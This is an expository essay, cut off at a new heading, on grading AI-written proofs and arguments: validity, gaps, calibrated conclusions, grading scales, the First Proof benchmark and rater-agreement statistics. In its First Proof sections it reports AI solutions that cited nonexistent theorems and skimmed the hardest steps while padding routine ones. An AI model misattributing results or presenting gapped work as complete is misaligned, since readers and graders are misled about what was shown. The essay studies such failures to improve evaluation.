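# Scoring the logical validity and calibrated conclusions of AI-generated arguments

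## What it means for an argument to be valid and its conclusion calibrated

Language models now write many proofs, philosophical arguments and research reports. Before relying on one, a reader needs to know whether its steps establish anything and whether its conclusion accurately states what they establish. Even when every step in a proof is correct, the conclusion can be overstated or unnecessarily hedged. Scoring an argument therefore means rating both its validity and the calibration of its conclusion, which requires defining both terms first.

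### Validity and soundness

A premise is a statement that the author of an argument assumes. An inference is a step from premises or earlier results to a new statement. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) gives an example of an argument that is valid but almost certainly unsound: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is almost certainly unsound because Aunt Dahlia almost certainly has some false beliefs. The distinction between validity and soundness seldom matters in mathematics, where the premises are axioms, definitions and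 theorems that nobody disputes, but it matters more in philosophy, where people often disagree about the premises themselves.

If an argument is valid whenever its premises mean the conclusion "must be true", some arguments count as valid even though the conclusion can't be deduced from the premises. *Logical Consequence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard counterexample, "x is water, therefore x is H₂O." If water is necessarily H₂O, the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, yet people had to discover this empirically and could not have deduced it. The problem is worse in mathematics, where all theorems are usually considered necessary truths. The argument "n is an integer, therefore n³−n is divisible by 6" can never lead from truth to falsehood, but it is worthless as a proof because it leaves out the reasoning, so a usable rating has to examine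 an argument's steps.

The strictest standard of validity is David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which Nesterov (2026) describes in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. Under this definition, a proof is a sequence of formal statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in that form.

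Software can check something close to validity. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language whose compiler can check a proof mechanically because every step in such a language has a single precise interpretation (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*). *Ax-Prover* (2025), which describes a system that writes Lean proofs, counts a proof as verified only if the file compiles without errors and contains no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing step.

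Proofs in ordinary prose need a reader to check them. A model grader is a language model prompted or trained to read a proof and return a score. It can miss a real error or report one that is not there, as Huang and Yang (2025) observed in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

### Why arguments leave things out

"Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal" omits the premise that humans are mortal. Logicians call an argument with a hidden premise an enthymeme. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, because spelling out what the listener already believes wastes time. Mathematicians leave things out too. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that authors often leave gaps on purpose and that refereeing limits some kinds of gap. How much an author can leave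 out depends on the audience. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, note that an expert may prefer a compressed proof and supply the omitted steps, while a novice needs to see them written out.

In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami examines and rejects three ways of defining a gap by comparison with a fully formal proof.

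- Suppose a gap is any inference for which the author gave no formal derivation. Then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians regard as complete.
- Suppose instead that a gap is an inference for which no formal derivation is possible. Then a one-line "proof" that jumps from the axioms to the prime number theorem has no gap, since a formal derivation of that theorem exists.
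- The remaining option is to say that a gap is an inference nobody could *routinely* formalize. This is closer to what mathematicians mean, but no one has given "routinely" a precise sense, and in practice formalizing an existing proof is almost never routine.

What survives is a standard that refers to readers and what they can reasonably fill in.

### Valid, gapped and broken

As a rating, *valid* means that an argument is complete enough for its intended reader to check. An argument is *gapped* if it leaves out a needed step or premise that someone could plausibly supply. It is *broken* if its conclusion depends on a false or unjustified step with no evident fix. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) discusses similar notions from the philosophy of mathematics. A proof is "transferable" if it can convince a typical expert who has only the text and prior knowledge, and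 "fixable" if other experts can correct its mistakes.

The following argument that n³−n is divisible by 6 for every integer n is valid. The expression factors as (n−1)n(n+1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1, the product is divisible by 6.

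If we delete the remark about common factors, the text goes straight from "divisible by 2 and by 3" to "divisible by 6". The step is correct, but the argument is gapped because the rule that justifies the step is missing. Most readers will supply the rule without noticing.

Finally, suppose the author writes that the product is divisible by 2 and by 6, hence by 12. Both premises are true, but n=2 gives 8−2=6, which is not a multiple of 12. The argument is broken and cannot be repaired, because its conclusion is false. The mistake is in the rule that the gapped version left out. Because 2 and 6 share a factor of 2, a single factor of 2 in the product can account for both divisibilities.

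That connection makes gaps hard to judge. Hamami uses Don Fallis's taxonomy of gaps, and any of its categories could fit the gapped version. If the author knows the rule and omits it to save space, the gap is "enthymematic". If the author never checked the step, the gap is "untraversed". If the author believes that any two divisors can be multiplied, the gap is "inferential", because the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. The text is the same in all three cases, so a rater who has only the text cannot tell which kind of gap it contains and can only judge whether a reader could fill it.

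Raters also disagree about which reader to imagine. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs model graders to flag a suspicious step only if the proof fails without it and a competent reader could not supply the justification by standard methods. The gapped version passes this test, since the rule about common factors is standard. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) is stricter. Its standard is what a competition submission would need. It lists asserting a divisibility with no intermediate steps as a sign of a justification gap, and it counts a proof with an essential gap as incorrect. The same proof could therefore pass one grader and fail the other even if both followed their instructions correctly.

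Huang and Yang, whose system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, distinguish gapped arguments from broken ones by how the grader proceeds after finding a flaw. After a "critical error", their model grader must stop checking anything that relies on the bad step. After a "justification gap", it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. They concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, since some readers may see a gap where others see a concise argument.

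### Calibrated conclusions

So far the ratings have concerned the steps. Keep the valid argument exactly as it stands and change only the sentence at the end.

The conclusion "n³−n is divisible by 6 for every integer n" is calibrated because it matches what the argument established. If the argument had left part of the question open, a calibrated conclusion would have included that limitation.

An overstatement is a claim that goes beyond what the argument or evidence established, whether or not the claim is true. For example, an author who proves only that n³−n is divisible by 6 overstates the result by concluding that nᵏ−n is divisible by 6 for every positive odd k. The conclusion is true because, when k is odd, n²−1 divides nᵏ⁻¹−1, so n³−n divides nᵏ−n. Adding that line to the argument would justify the conclusion.

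If an argument proves that n³−n is divisible by 6 for every integer n, the conclusion "n³−n is often divisible by 6" is an understatement. It is true, but it claims less than the argument established, because it leaves out that the result holds for every integer, which was the reason for having a proof.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, describes the same idea in terms of which claims the evidence licenses. A claim may be true before the evidence licenses it. Li wants every report to state both the claim that the evidence licenses and the stronger one that it does not. In one example, it would be an overstatement to say that Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates research hypotheses, discovered new treatments for acute myeloid leukemia. The calibrated claim is that it proposed existing drugs for a new use, and that selected candidates showed anti-tumour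 activity in particular cell lines in the laboratory. This correction changes the scope and the kind of claim, which adding "may" and "possibly" to the original sentence would not have done.

Li's formal definition addresses overstatement but not understatement, though. It selects the strongest claim that the argument supports and that is no stronger than the author's original claim. Given "often divisible by 6", it returns "often divisible by 6", even if the argument supports a stronger claim. That is a sensible safeguard against overstatement, but a scorer who cares about understatement has to compare the conclusion with everything the argument established. Li also offers a framework rather than a study, so it provides no evidence that raters can apply the idea consistently.

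In work on language models, "calibrated" more commonly has a different, numerical meaning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. This kind of calibration can only be measured over a whole population of predictions, whereas a rater can judge whether a single argument's conclusion is calibrated by comparing its last sentence with its steps.

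A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated numerically and still not match the support its arguments provide. Suppose it writes 100 proofs, of which 70 are valid with true conclusions and 30 are broken with false ones, and it attaches "70% confident" to each. Its numerical calibration is perfect, because 70% of the conclusions are true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives zero calibration error but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yet 70% is too low for the valid proofs, which need no hedge, and too high for the broken ones, whose steps do nothing to support their conclusions.

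*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a further sense, "faithful calibration", which is whether the decisiveness of a model's wording matches its internal confidence. A model that has high internal confidence in a false theorem and states it flatly does well on this measure, even though its conclusion is overstated.

### Validity, calibration and the right answer

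The variations on n³−n fit in a small table.

| Steps | Stated conclusion | Validity | Calibration | Is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2 and by 3, no common factor, so by 6 | Divisible by 6 for every n | Valid | Calibrated | Yes |
| The same | nᵏ−n divisible by 6 for every positive odd k | Valid | Overstated | Yes |
| The same | Often divisible by 6 | Valid | Understated | Yes |
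| By 2 and by 3, so by 6 | Divisible by 6, if divisibility by 2 and by 3 is enough | Gapped | Calibrated | Yes |
| By 2 and by 6, so by 12 | Divisible by 12 for every n | Broken | Overstated | No |
| The same | Divisible by 6; the step to 12 is unjustified | Broken | Calibrated | Yes |

The calibration rating takes all its values while the valid steps stay the same, so a validity rating does not determine it. A calibrated conclusion also does not imply a valid argument. In the last row, a model tries to prove divisibility by 12, makes the bad step, notices it, and concludes only what it had already shown. Its attempt at 12 is still invalid, but its conclusion is calibrated. Huang and Yang prompt their problem-solving model to behave this way. If it cannot find a complete solution, it must say so and state only what it has rigorously proved.

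Neither the validity score nor the calibration score determines the other, but in practice they will correlate, because a broken argument with an unqualified conclusion is always overstated. An argument that ends "for every positive odd k" is strictly invalid, since its steps never reach that line, but a rater who scores it this way penalizes the same fault in both scores. To keep the scores separate, the rater has to judge validity up to the last claim the steps aim to prove, here the divisibility of n³−n by 6, and then compare the stated conclusion with that claim.

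Neither score measures whether the answer is right. The conclusion in the second row of the table is true but overstated. The broken argument for 12 gives correct results at n=3, 4 and 5, where n³−n equals 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 12, so a spot check could easily miss the flaw.

Real solutions can also have a right answer and an error in the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three AI models to 79 hard physics questions. In 130 the answer was right and the reasoning had no error, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. So about 16% of the right answers came with a false step. The share with an invalid argument could be lower or higher, because the labels record the first false statement even if the answer didn't depend on it, and they don't count an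 omitted proof as an error.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders accepted only 59.5% of the proofs in which OpenAI's o3 reached the correct final answer to a competition problem. Other models with similar final-answer accuracy did significantly better, so scoring only the final answers would have missed this difference.

A right answer is still some evidence of good reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models looked for defects in one model's solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition with integer answers. The panel reported 0.17 fatal defects per solution when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong. Petrov and colleagues wanted to compare only correct proofs, so they checked the final answer and, separately, that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

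Many questions have no answer key. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but people can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. They argue that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than the conclusions they support, and their dataset depends on this being true.

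## Scales for rating a proof as broken, gapped or valid

Graders of AI-generated proofs reduce the faults they find to one score, using scales with between two and eight levels. These scales differ most in how they rate proofs with a fixable mistake or omission.

### What the levels mean

The human graders of the Open Proof Corpus marked each proof correct or incorrect. A two-level scale is quick to apply, and the marks are easy to count. But the grader has to mark every gapped proof as one or the other, and the score doesn't show which proofs were borderline.

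DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 DeepSeek model that writes and grades proofs, uses three scores. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, with every step justified, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. These scores roughly match valid, gapped and broken, but 0.5 covers minor errors as well as omissions, and a proof with a critical gap scores 0 even if every statement in it is true.

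Mathematical olympiads mark each problem out of 7, and ProofBench, a dataset of AI proofs graded by experts, uses the same range. The usual olympiad interpretation divides the marks into four bands: 7 for a complete solution, 5 or 6 for a solution with a small repairable flaw, 1 to 4 for partial progress, and 0 for nothing useful. The marks for partial progress do not measure validity, since a contestant might get 2 either for a valid proof of a helpful lemma or for a full proof of the theorem with a fatal error in the middle.

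QEDBench, a benchmark of university-level proofs, has six levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The 0.9 level lets graders deduct 0.1 for a small flaw instead of 0.25.

The remaining scale comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. Its referees use the verdicts of a mathematics journal, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, define as follows:

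- *Essentially flawless*: all disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that someone can readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: there is a flaw in how the proof carries out its strategy, and fixing it takes significant work.
- *Reject*: the proof follows a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage.

Here the levels describe how much work is left, which suits a reader who is deciding whether to use the proof.

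The table shows where four kinds of defect fall on each scale. The ProofBench row follows olympiad grading conventions, and the QEDBench row is only an interpretation of how its levels are spaced.

| Scale | Fatal error | Repairable error | Omitted step | Flaw of exposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Incorrect | Either, depending on the grader's strictness | Either, depending on the grader's strictness | Correct |
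| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 for a detail, 0 for a critical gap | 1, if the steps are still clear |
| ProofBench | 0 to 4, depending on progress | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 if small, lower if it was the hard part | 7 |
| QEDBench | 0 or 0.25 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.9 |
| First Proof, second batch | Reject | Minor revisions if the fix needs no checking, otherwise major | Minor revisions if the fix needs no checking, otherwise major | Essentially flawless or minor revisions |

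The scales differ mostly in the two middle columns. A proof with one repairable error might be marked "incorrect" in one dataset, score 0.5 in another and get 6 out of 7 in a third. This makes pass rates from different benchmarks hard to compare, even when the problems are equally difficult.

People may also be tempted to average numerical levels. Ten proofs that each score 0.5 have the same mean as five perfect proofs and five worthless ones, but the second set is much more useful to someone who needs proofs to build on, as long as the scores show which five are perfect. Reporting the number of proofs at each level preserves this difference.

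### From single steps to a verdict

All of these scales rate a whole proof, but errors occur in particular steps. How an error affects the verdict depends on which other statements rely on it. The diagram below shows an argument that 6 divides n³−n, with two false statements in it. An arrow means the argument uses one statement to reach another.

```
A. n³−n = (n−1)n(n+1)
   |
   +--> B. At least one factor is even, so 2 divides n³−n -----+
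   |                                                           |
   +--> C. One factor is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides n³−n ---+--> F. 6 divides n³−n
   |                                                           |
   |    D. If a and b divide a number, so does ab (FALSE) -----+
   |
   +--> E. Exactly one factor is even (FALSE)
```

Statement D is the false rule behind the earlier argument for divisibility by 12, and the conclusion depends on it. Statement E is also false, because at n=3 the factors are 2, 3 and 4, and two of them are even. But nothing depends on E, so a reader can delete it without affecting the conclusion.

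The diagram shows whether the conclusion depends on a false step, but not whether the step can be repaired. Here D needs only the missing condition about common factors, but nothing could repair the argument for 12. The same false rule can therefore be a minor error in one proof and an irreparable one in another. A proof whose false step is easy to replace falls between gapped and broken, and the "repairable error" column has to cover this case.

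Suppose a grader gives each statement 1 if it is true and follows from whatever points to it, and 0 otherwise. F gets 1 because it follows from B, C and D. The grader could then combine the six scores by taking the lowest score among the steps that the conclusion needs, multiplying all the scores, or counting the errors.

| Version of the argument | Weakest needed step | Product of all steps | Number of errors |
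|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D repaired, E left in | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D left false, E deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D repaired, E deleted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once D is right, the argument proves its conclusion whether or not E is there. Only the weakest-needed-step rule gives that result in all four versions. The product falls to 0 because of a remark that the proof doesn't use, though multiplying only the needed steps would fix this. The error count is 1 both for a proof that works and for one that rests on a false rule.

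Fractional scores cause further problems for each rule. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct and the errors are independent. Twenty steps at 95% each give a 36% chance that the whole proof is right. But if the author leaves out half of the steps and the grader still gives the remaining ten 95% each, the product rises to 60%, so an author can raise the score by writing less down. Multiplying also overstates the risk of error when the grader's doubts all come from one source, such as an unfamiliar definition that appears in every step. And if the scores measure severity, so that 0.5 means "a detail is missing", the product means very little. Two missing details would give 0.25, although a reader could supply both in a minute.

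Dividing the number of errors by the length of the proof creates a different problem, because a proof with forty correct routine steps and one missing crucial lemma scores about 98%. Counting only fatal errors, as *Reasoning Jury* did, removes most of this problem, but someone still has to decide which errors are fatal, which is the hard part of grading.

Scoring a proof by its weakest needed step has faults too. A proof with one doubtful step gets the same score as one with ten equally doubtful steps, although the second is much more likely to contain an error. If the author gives two independent proofs of a lemma and one fails, the lemma still stands, so the grader has to use the better of the two. The rule also doesn't distinguish a false step with an easy fix from one that can't be fixed. I would still start from this rule because it bases the score on the steps the conclusion depends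 on.

Two solutions from First Proof's second batch match the two false statements in the diagram. In the middle of one solution to a computability problem, a referee found a strategy overview that was "at best misleading" and perhaps false. No step used it, and the solution passed. A solution to a probability problem relied on a comparison theorem to which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample, and all three recommended rejection. That solution also contained correct results, including a proof that the inequality in question fails for a range of values. A dependency graph can have several end points, and a grader who scores each one separately can keep the results that are still valid.

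In practice, graders aren't given a graph. Abouzaid and colleagues report a correct solution in lattice theory whose technical arguments were so interleaved that one referee found it hard to check line by line. In a topology solution, the author's choice of framework was clear only from a single passing use of the word "cellular". Poor exposition makes logical defects harder to find, so it affects how far anyone can trust a validity score, even though it isn't a logical defect itself.

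### First Proof's second batch

First Proof began in February 2026 without any grading. The organizers posted ten problems and gave companies and the public a week to work on them. According to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, AI systems collectively solved at least six. But some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was often unclear how much a human had helped.

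For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. They collected ten unpublished problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that a referee had already checked. They also tried the problems on several models in advance, and none solved any of the final ten. This filter made the test harder than a random sample of research problems.

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and check their work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil had no solution to the sixth problem because of an API failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

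The organizers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, who met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees gave the most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. They could ask one another clarifying questions about the mathematics, but each had to judge independently. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict.

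| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Solutions passed if they were rated "minor revisions" or better. By that standard, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The number of problems solved would fall to three if only essentially flawless solutions counted, and rise to nine if solutions needing major revisions also counted. The Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted at least four of its system's calls, so its results probably understate what the system could do.

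The total for the best system, ProofCouncil, is also uncertain. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven" and explains that some answers fell on the edge of the pass mark. The editors' decisions put it at six. A seventh might have come from the problem lost to the API failure, where the editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have received "essentially flawless".

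The referees repeatedly saw solutions that worked through routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. These solutions sometimes attributed a key point to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the result. One solution about matroids treated easy material at length, then gave only a vague paragraph where the crucial step should have been. Such a proof would score too high if graded by its share of correct steps or by a random sample of its lines, so a grader with limited time should check the hardest step first.

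False citations can hide this kind of gap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the metric geometry problem quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Every later step follows from the quoted theorem, so a grader who trusts citations would find nothing wrong. The same model's solution to a problem about random processes contained a smaller error that was harder to see. It cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions, and those exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem. The editors rejected both solutions.

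### Doubtful boundaries

Some referees asked the editors how to distinguish between the verdicts. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing it. If the referee was confident enough not to need to review the correction, the verdict was minor revisions. Otherwise, it was major revisions.

Asking whether an error has a routine repair is a better test than asking whether it is "small". An unproved claim can take months to prove even if it is only one line long, and some errors that fill a page have obvious corrections. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about Möbius bands cited a paper for a smooth construction, but the construction in that paper was not smooth enough. Citing a different paper repairs the proof, so the solution passed. The test still depends on the referee's confidence,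 and two experts may disagree about how routine a repair would be.

The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. Under this rule, UCLA's topology solution passed even though the referees agreed that it was correct but below publication standard. ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius band problem also passed, although it adapted parts of a published paper line by line without citing it, which would probably have got a human author rejected immediately.

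As a result, "minor revisions" is a poor guide to whether a proof is gapped. Most complaints in the editors' summaries of the 12 solutions with that verdict concern exposition and missing or wrong citations, and many of those proofs were valid. Moskowitz notes that referees recorded whether they gave a middle grade because of mathematical mistakes or inadequate citations. Anyone using the results to study validity needs that extra label.

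Referees split or hesitated over three solutions in particular:

- On ProofCouncil's solution to the computability problem, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and another "minor revisions". The editors took the lower verdict. Both referees thought the mathematics was correct.
- On ProofCouncil's matroid solution, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. The proof relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution.
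- On ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras, all three referees recommended major revisions, but one placed it between that and outright rejection. The solution cited a paper for its main technical result without showing how to apply it. The editors chose major revisions.

The matroid and von Neumann algebra solutions have much the same defect, a central claim that the cited literature does not supply, but they received different verdicts. This may be justified, because one referee said the von Neumann algebra approach does work, whereas the matroid referees only thought the missing fact was probably true. Still, the difference between major revisions and rejection is evidently small. Neither solution passed, so the choice between those two verdicts does not affect the count of seven solved problems.

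Partial answers caused a less obvious problem, because the verdicts measure whether a solution did enough of the task as well as whether its steps hold. An honest partial proof can therefore get the same rating as a false claim of success. The probability problem was to find the values of p for which a certain inequality always holds, and its human authors had only a partial answer. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of values and found counterexamples in another range. All three referees recommended minor revisions, because what it proved was correct and partly new. ProofCouncil also made real progress on the metric geometry problem and clearly stated that it had not proved the main result, but the editors rejected that solution. They gave the same verdict to the solution with the invented theorem.

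Two days is also a short time for this work. Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that a journal editor implicitly asks a referee five questions at once, including whether the proof is correct and whether the exposition is adequate. Of these, correctness is the one referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs. It helps that First Proof's solutions were at most 12 pages long and that at least two experts read each one. But Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Moskowitz that a main finding was how hard the solutions were to check.

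### The third batch

In October 2026 First Proof replaced the single verdict with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Roughly 30 referees rated each independently, again without knowing which system had written which proof (*Third Batch*, 2026). A correct proof with missing citations no longer has to get the same rating as a proof that contains a mathematical slip.

The organizers also introduced negative scores. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, and a system that declined to answer scored 0, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). In the second batch there had been no penalty for a wrong solution, so a system did best by always submitting something. If a solution scores either 1 or −1 and the system's chance of being right is p, the expected score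 from submitting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is above 0 only when p is more than one half. A system that can estimate its own chances should therefore decline to answer when it judges its proof more likely wrong than right.

Five systems attempted ten new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages:

| System | Problems correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
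| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

The organizers tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, directly; the others are harnesses. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined five problems, and three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. It ranks below MerLean on a plain count of correct answers, which includes no credit for declining. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

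Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, while ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888 and the OpenAI model's from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil's reported gain implies seven correct solutions in June, but the editors' decisions show six. The problems, the permitted length of the human proofs and the pass rule all changed between the batches, so the gain of two is only a rough measure of progress.

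The separate scores reveal weaknesses that a single verdict can hide. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but a third had negative average scores for exposition.

However, averaging brings back an older problem. If one referee gives a proof 1 and another gives it 0, the mean is 0.5, the same as when both see a moderate flaw. Under the third batch's rule, both proofs would count as correct. But in the first case, one referee may have found an error that the other missed, and only the individual reports could show this.

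The same number of solved problems can also mean different things under different grading procedures. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its system, Ansatz, solved nine of the same ten problems. ProofCouncil's count of nine comes from experts who read the arguments, whereas a language model graded Ansatz by comparing its recorded conclusions with the published answers. The model sorted the results into four categories: the conclusions agreed, they agreed but relied on cited results that Ansatz could not check, Ansatz proved strictly less, or the two contradicted each other. These categories are useful for rating a conclusion, but the paper describes the grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs.

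## How far expert raters agree, and why they differ

An expert's verdict on a proof is more credible if a second expert would have reached it independently. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same item the same score. Several statistics measure it, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Measuring agreement

In this invented example, raters A and B have each rated the same 100 arguments as broken, gapped or valid.

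| | B: broken | B: gapped | B: valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| A: gapped | 7 | 15 | 8 | 30 |
| A: valid | 1 | 7 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 38 | 30 | 32 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of arguments that both raters put at the same level. Here it is (30 + 15 + 22) / 100 = 0.67.

Some of that agreement would happen even if neither rater read anything. A calls 40% of the arguments broken and B calls 38% broken, so if they handed out those ratings at random, both would say "broken" about 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2% of the time. Adding the same products for gapped and valid gives a chance agreement of 0.152 + 0.090 + 0.096 = 0.338. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

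κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.67 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) ≈ 0.50

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, whether "broken" against "valid" or "broken" against "gapped". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights on a three-level scale, two ratings earn full credit if they match, half if they are one level apart and none if they are two levels apart. In the table, 30 arguments have ratings one level apart and 3 have ratings two levels apart, so the observed credit is 0.67 + 0.15 = 0.82. By chance, 42 arguments would have ratings one level apart and 24.2 would have ratings two levels apart, for a credit of 0.338 + 0.21 = 0.548. Weighted kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.60.

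The weighted figure is higher because A and B seldom disagree by two levels, with one rating an argument broken and the other valid. They do so on 3 arguments, against about 24 expected by chance, and they differ by one level on 30, against 42 expected by chance. Half credit for one-level differences doesn't raise the figure by itself, because chance agreement earns it too. If their 33 disagreements had split between one and two levels in the same ratio as chance, the weighted and unweighted figures would both be 0.50. If the disagreements had mostly been two-level ones, the weighted figure would be lower than the unweighted one.

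Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all the raters' scores pooled together. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a benchmark where different experts grade different problems. Analysts can also choose how to measure the distance between two ratings.

The intraclass correlation treats ratings as numbers, say 0, 1 and 2, and estimates what share of their variance comes from real differences between the arguments rather than from differences between raters and random error. That makes sense for marks out of 7. Using it on a three-level scale means assuming that broken is as far from gapped as gapped is from valid.

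| Measure | Value for the table above |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.60 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.70 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.70 |

The last three figures are higher because those measures square the distance between ratings, so small disagreements count even less. If a report doesn't name the measure, "a reliability of 0.7" could mean quite different levels of agreement.

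For ratings on the scale of broken, gapped and valid, I would use linearly weighted kappa with two raters and ordinal alpha with more. Linearly weighted kappa is easy to interpret on this scale because it is an average of the kappas for two yes-or-no questions, "is it broken?" (0.62 here) and "is it valid?" (0.58).

Publishing the full table is better still, because it shows which labels the raters disagree on. A and B agree much less about which arguments have gaps than about which ones are broken. At least one of them called 45 arguments gapped, but both did so for only 15 of those, or a third. For broken, it was 30 of 48, and for valid, 22 of 40.

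Kappa also depends on the share of arguments that are valid, even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each give the wrong verdict on 10% of proofs, independently of each other and of whether the proof is valid. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If half of the proofs are valid, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 95% are valid, each rater calls 86% of all proofs valid, chance agreement rises to about 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25.

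This drop in kappa reflects a real problem, though people sometimes dismiss it as a flaw in the statistic. In a set of 100 proofs with 5 broken ones, each rater would flag about 14, and fewer than 5 of those would be broken. Most "broken" ratings would therefore be wrong, which the raw agreement of 82% doesn't show. It is still a mistake to compare kappas from sets with very different shares of valid proofs, because kappa can fall as AI systems get more proofs right, even if the graders are just as careful.

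### Agreement on research-level AI proofs

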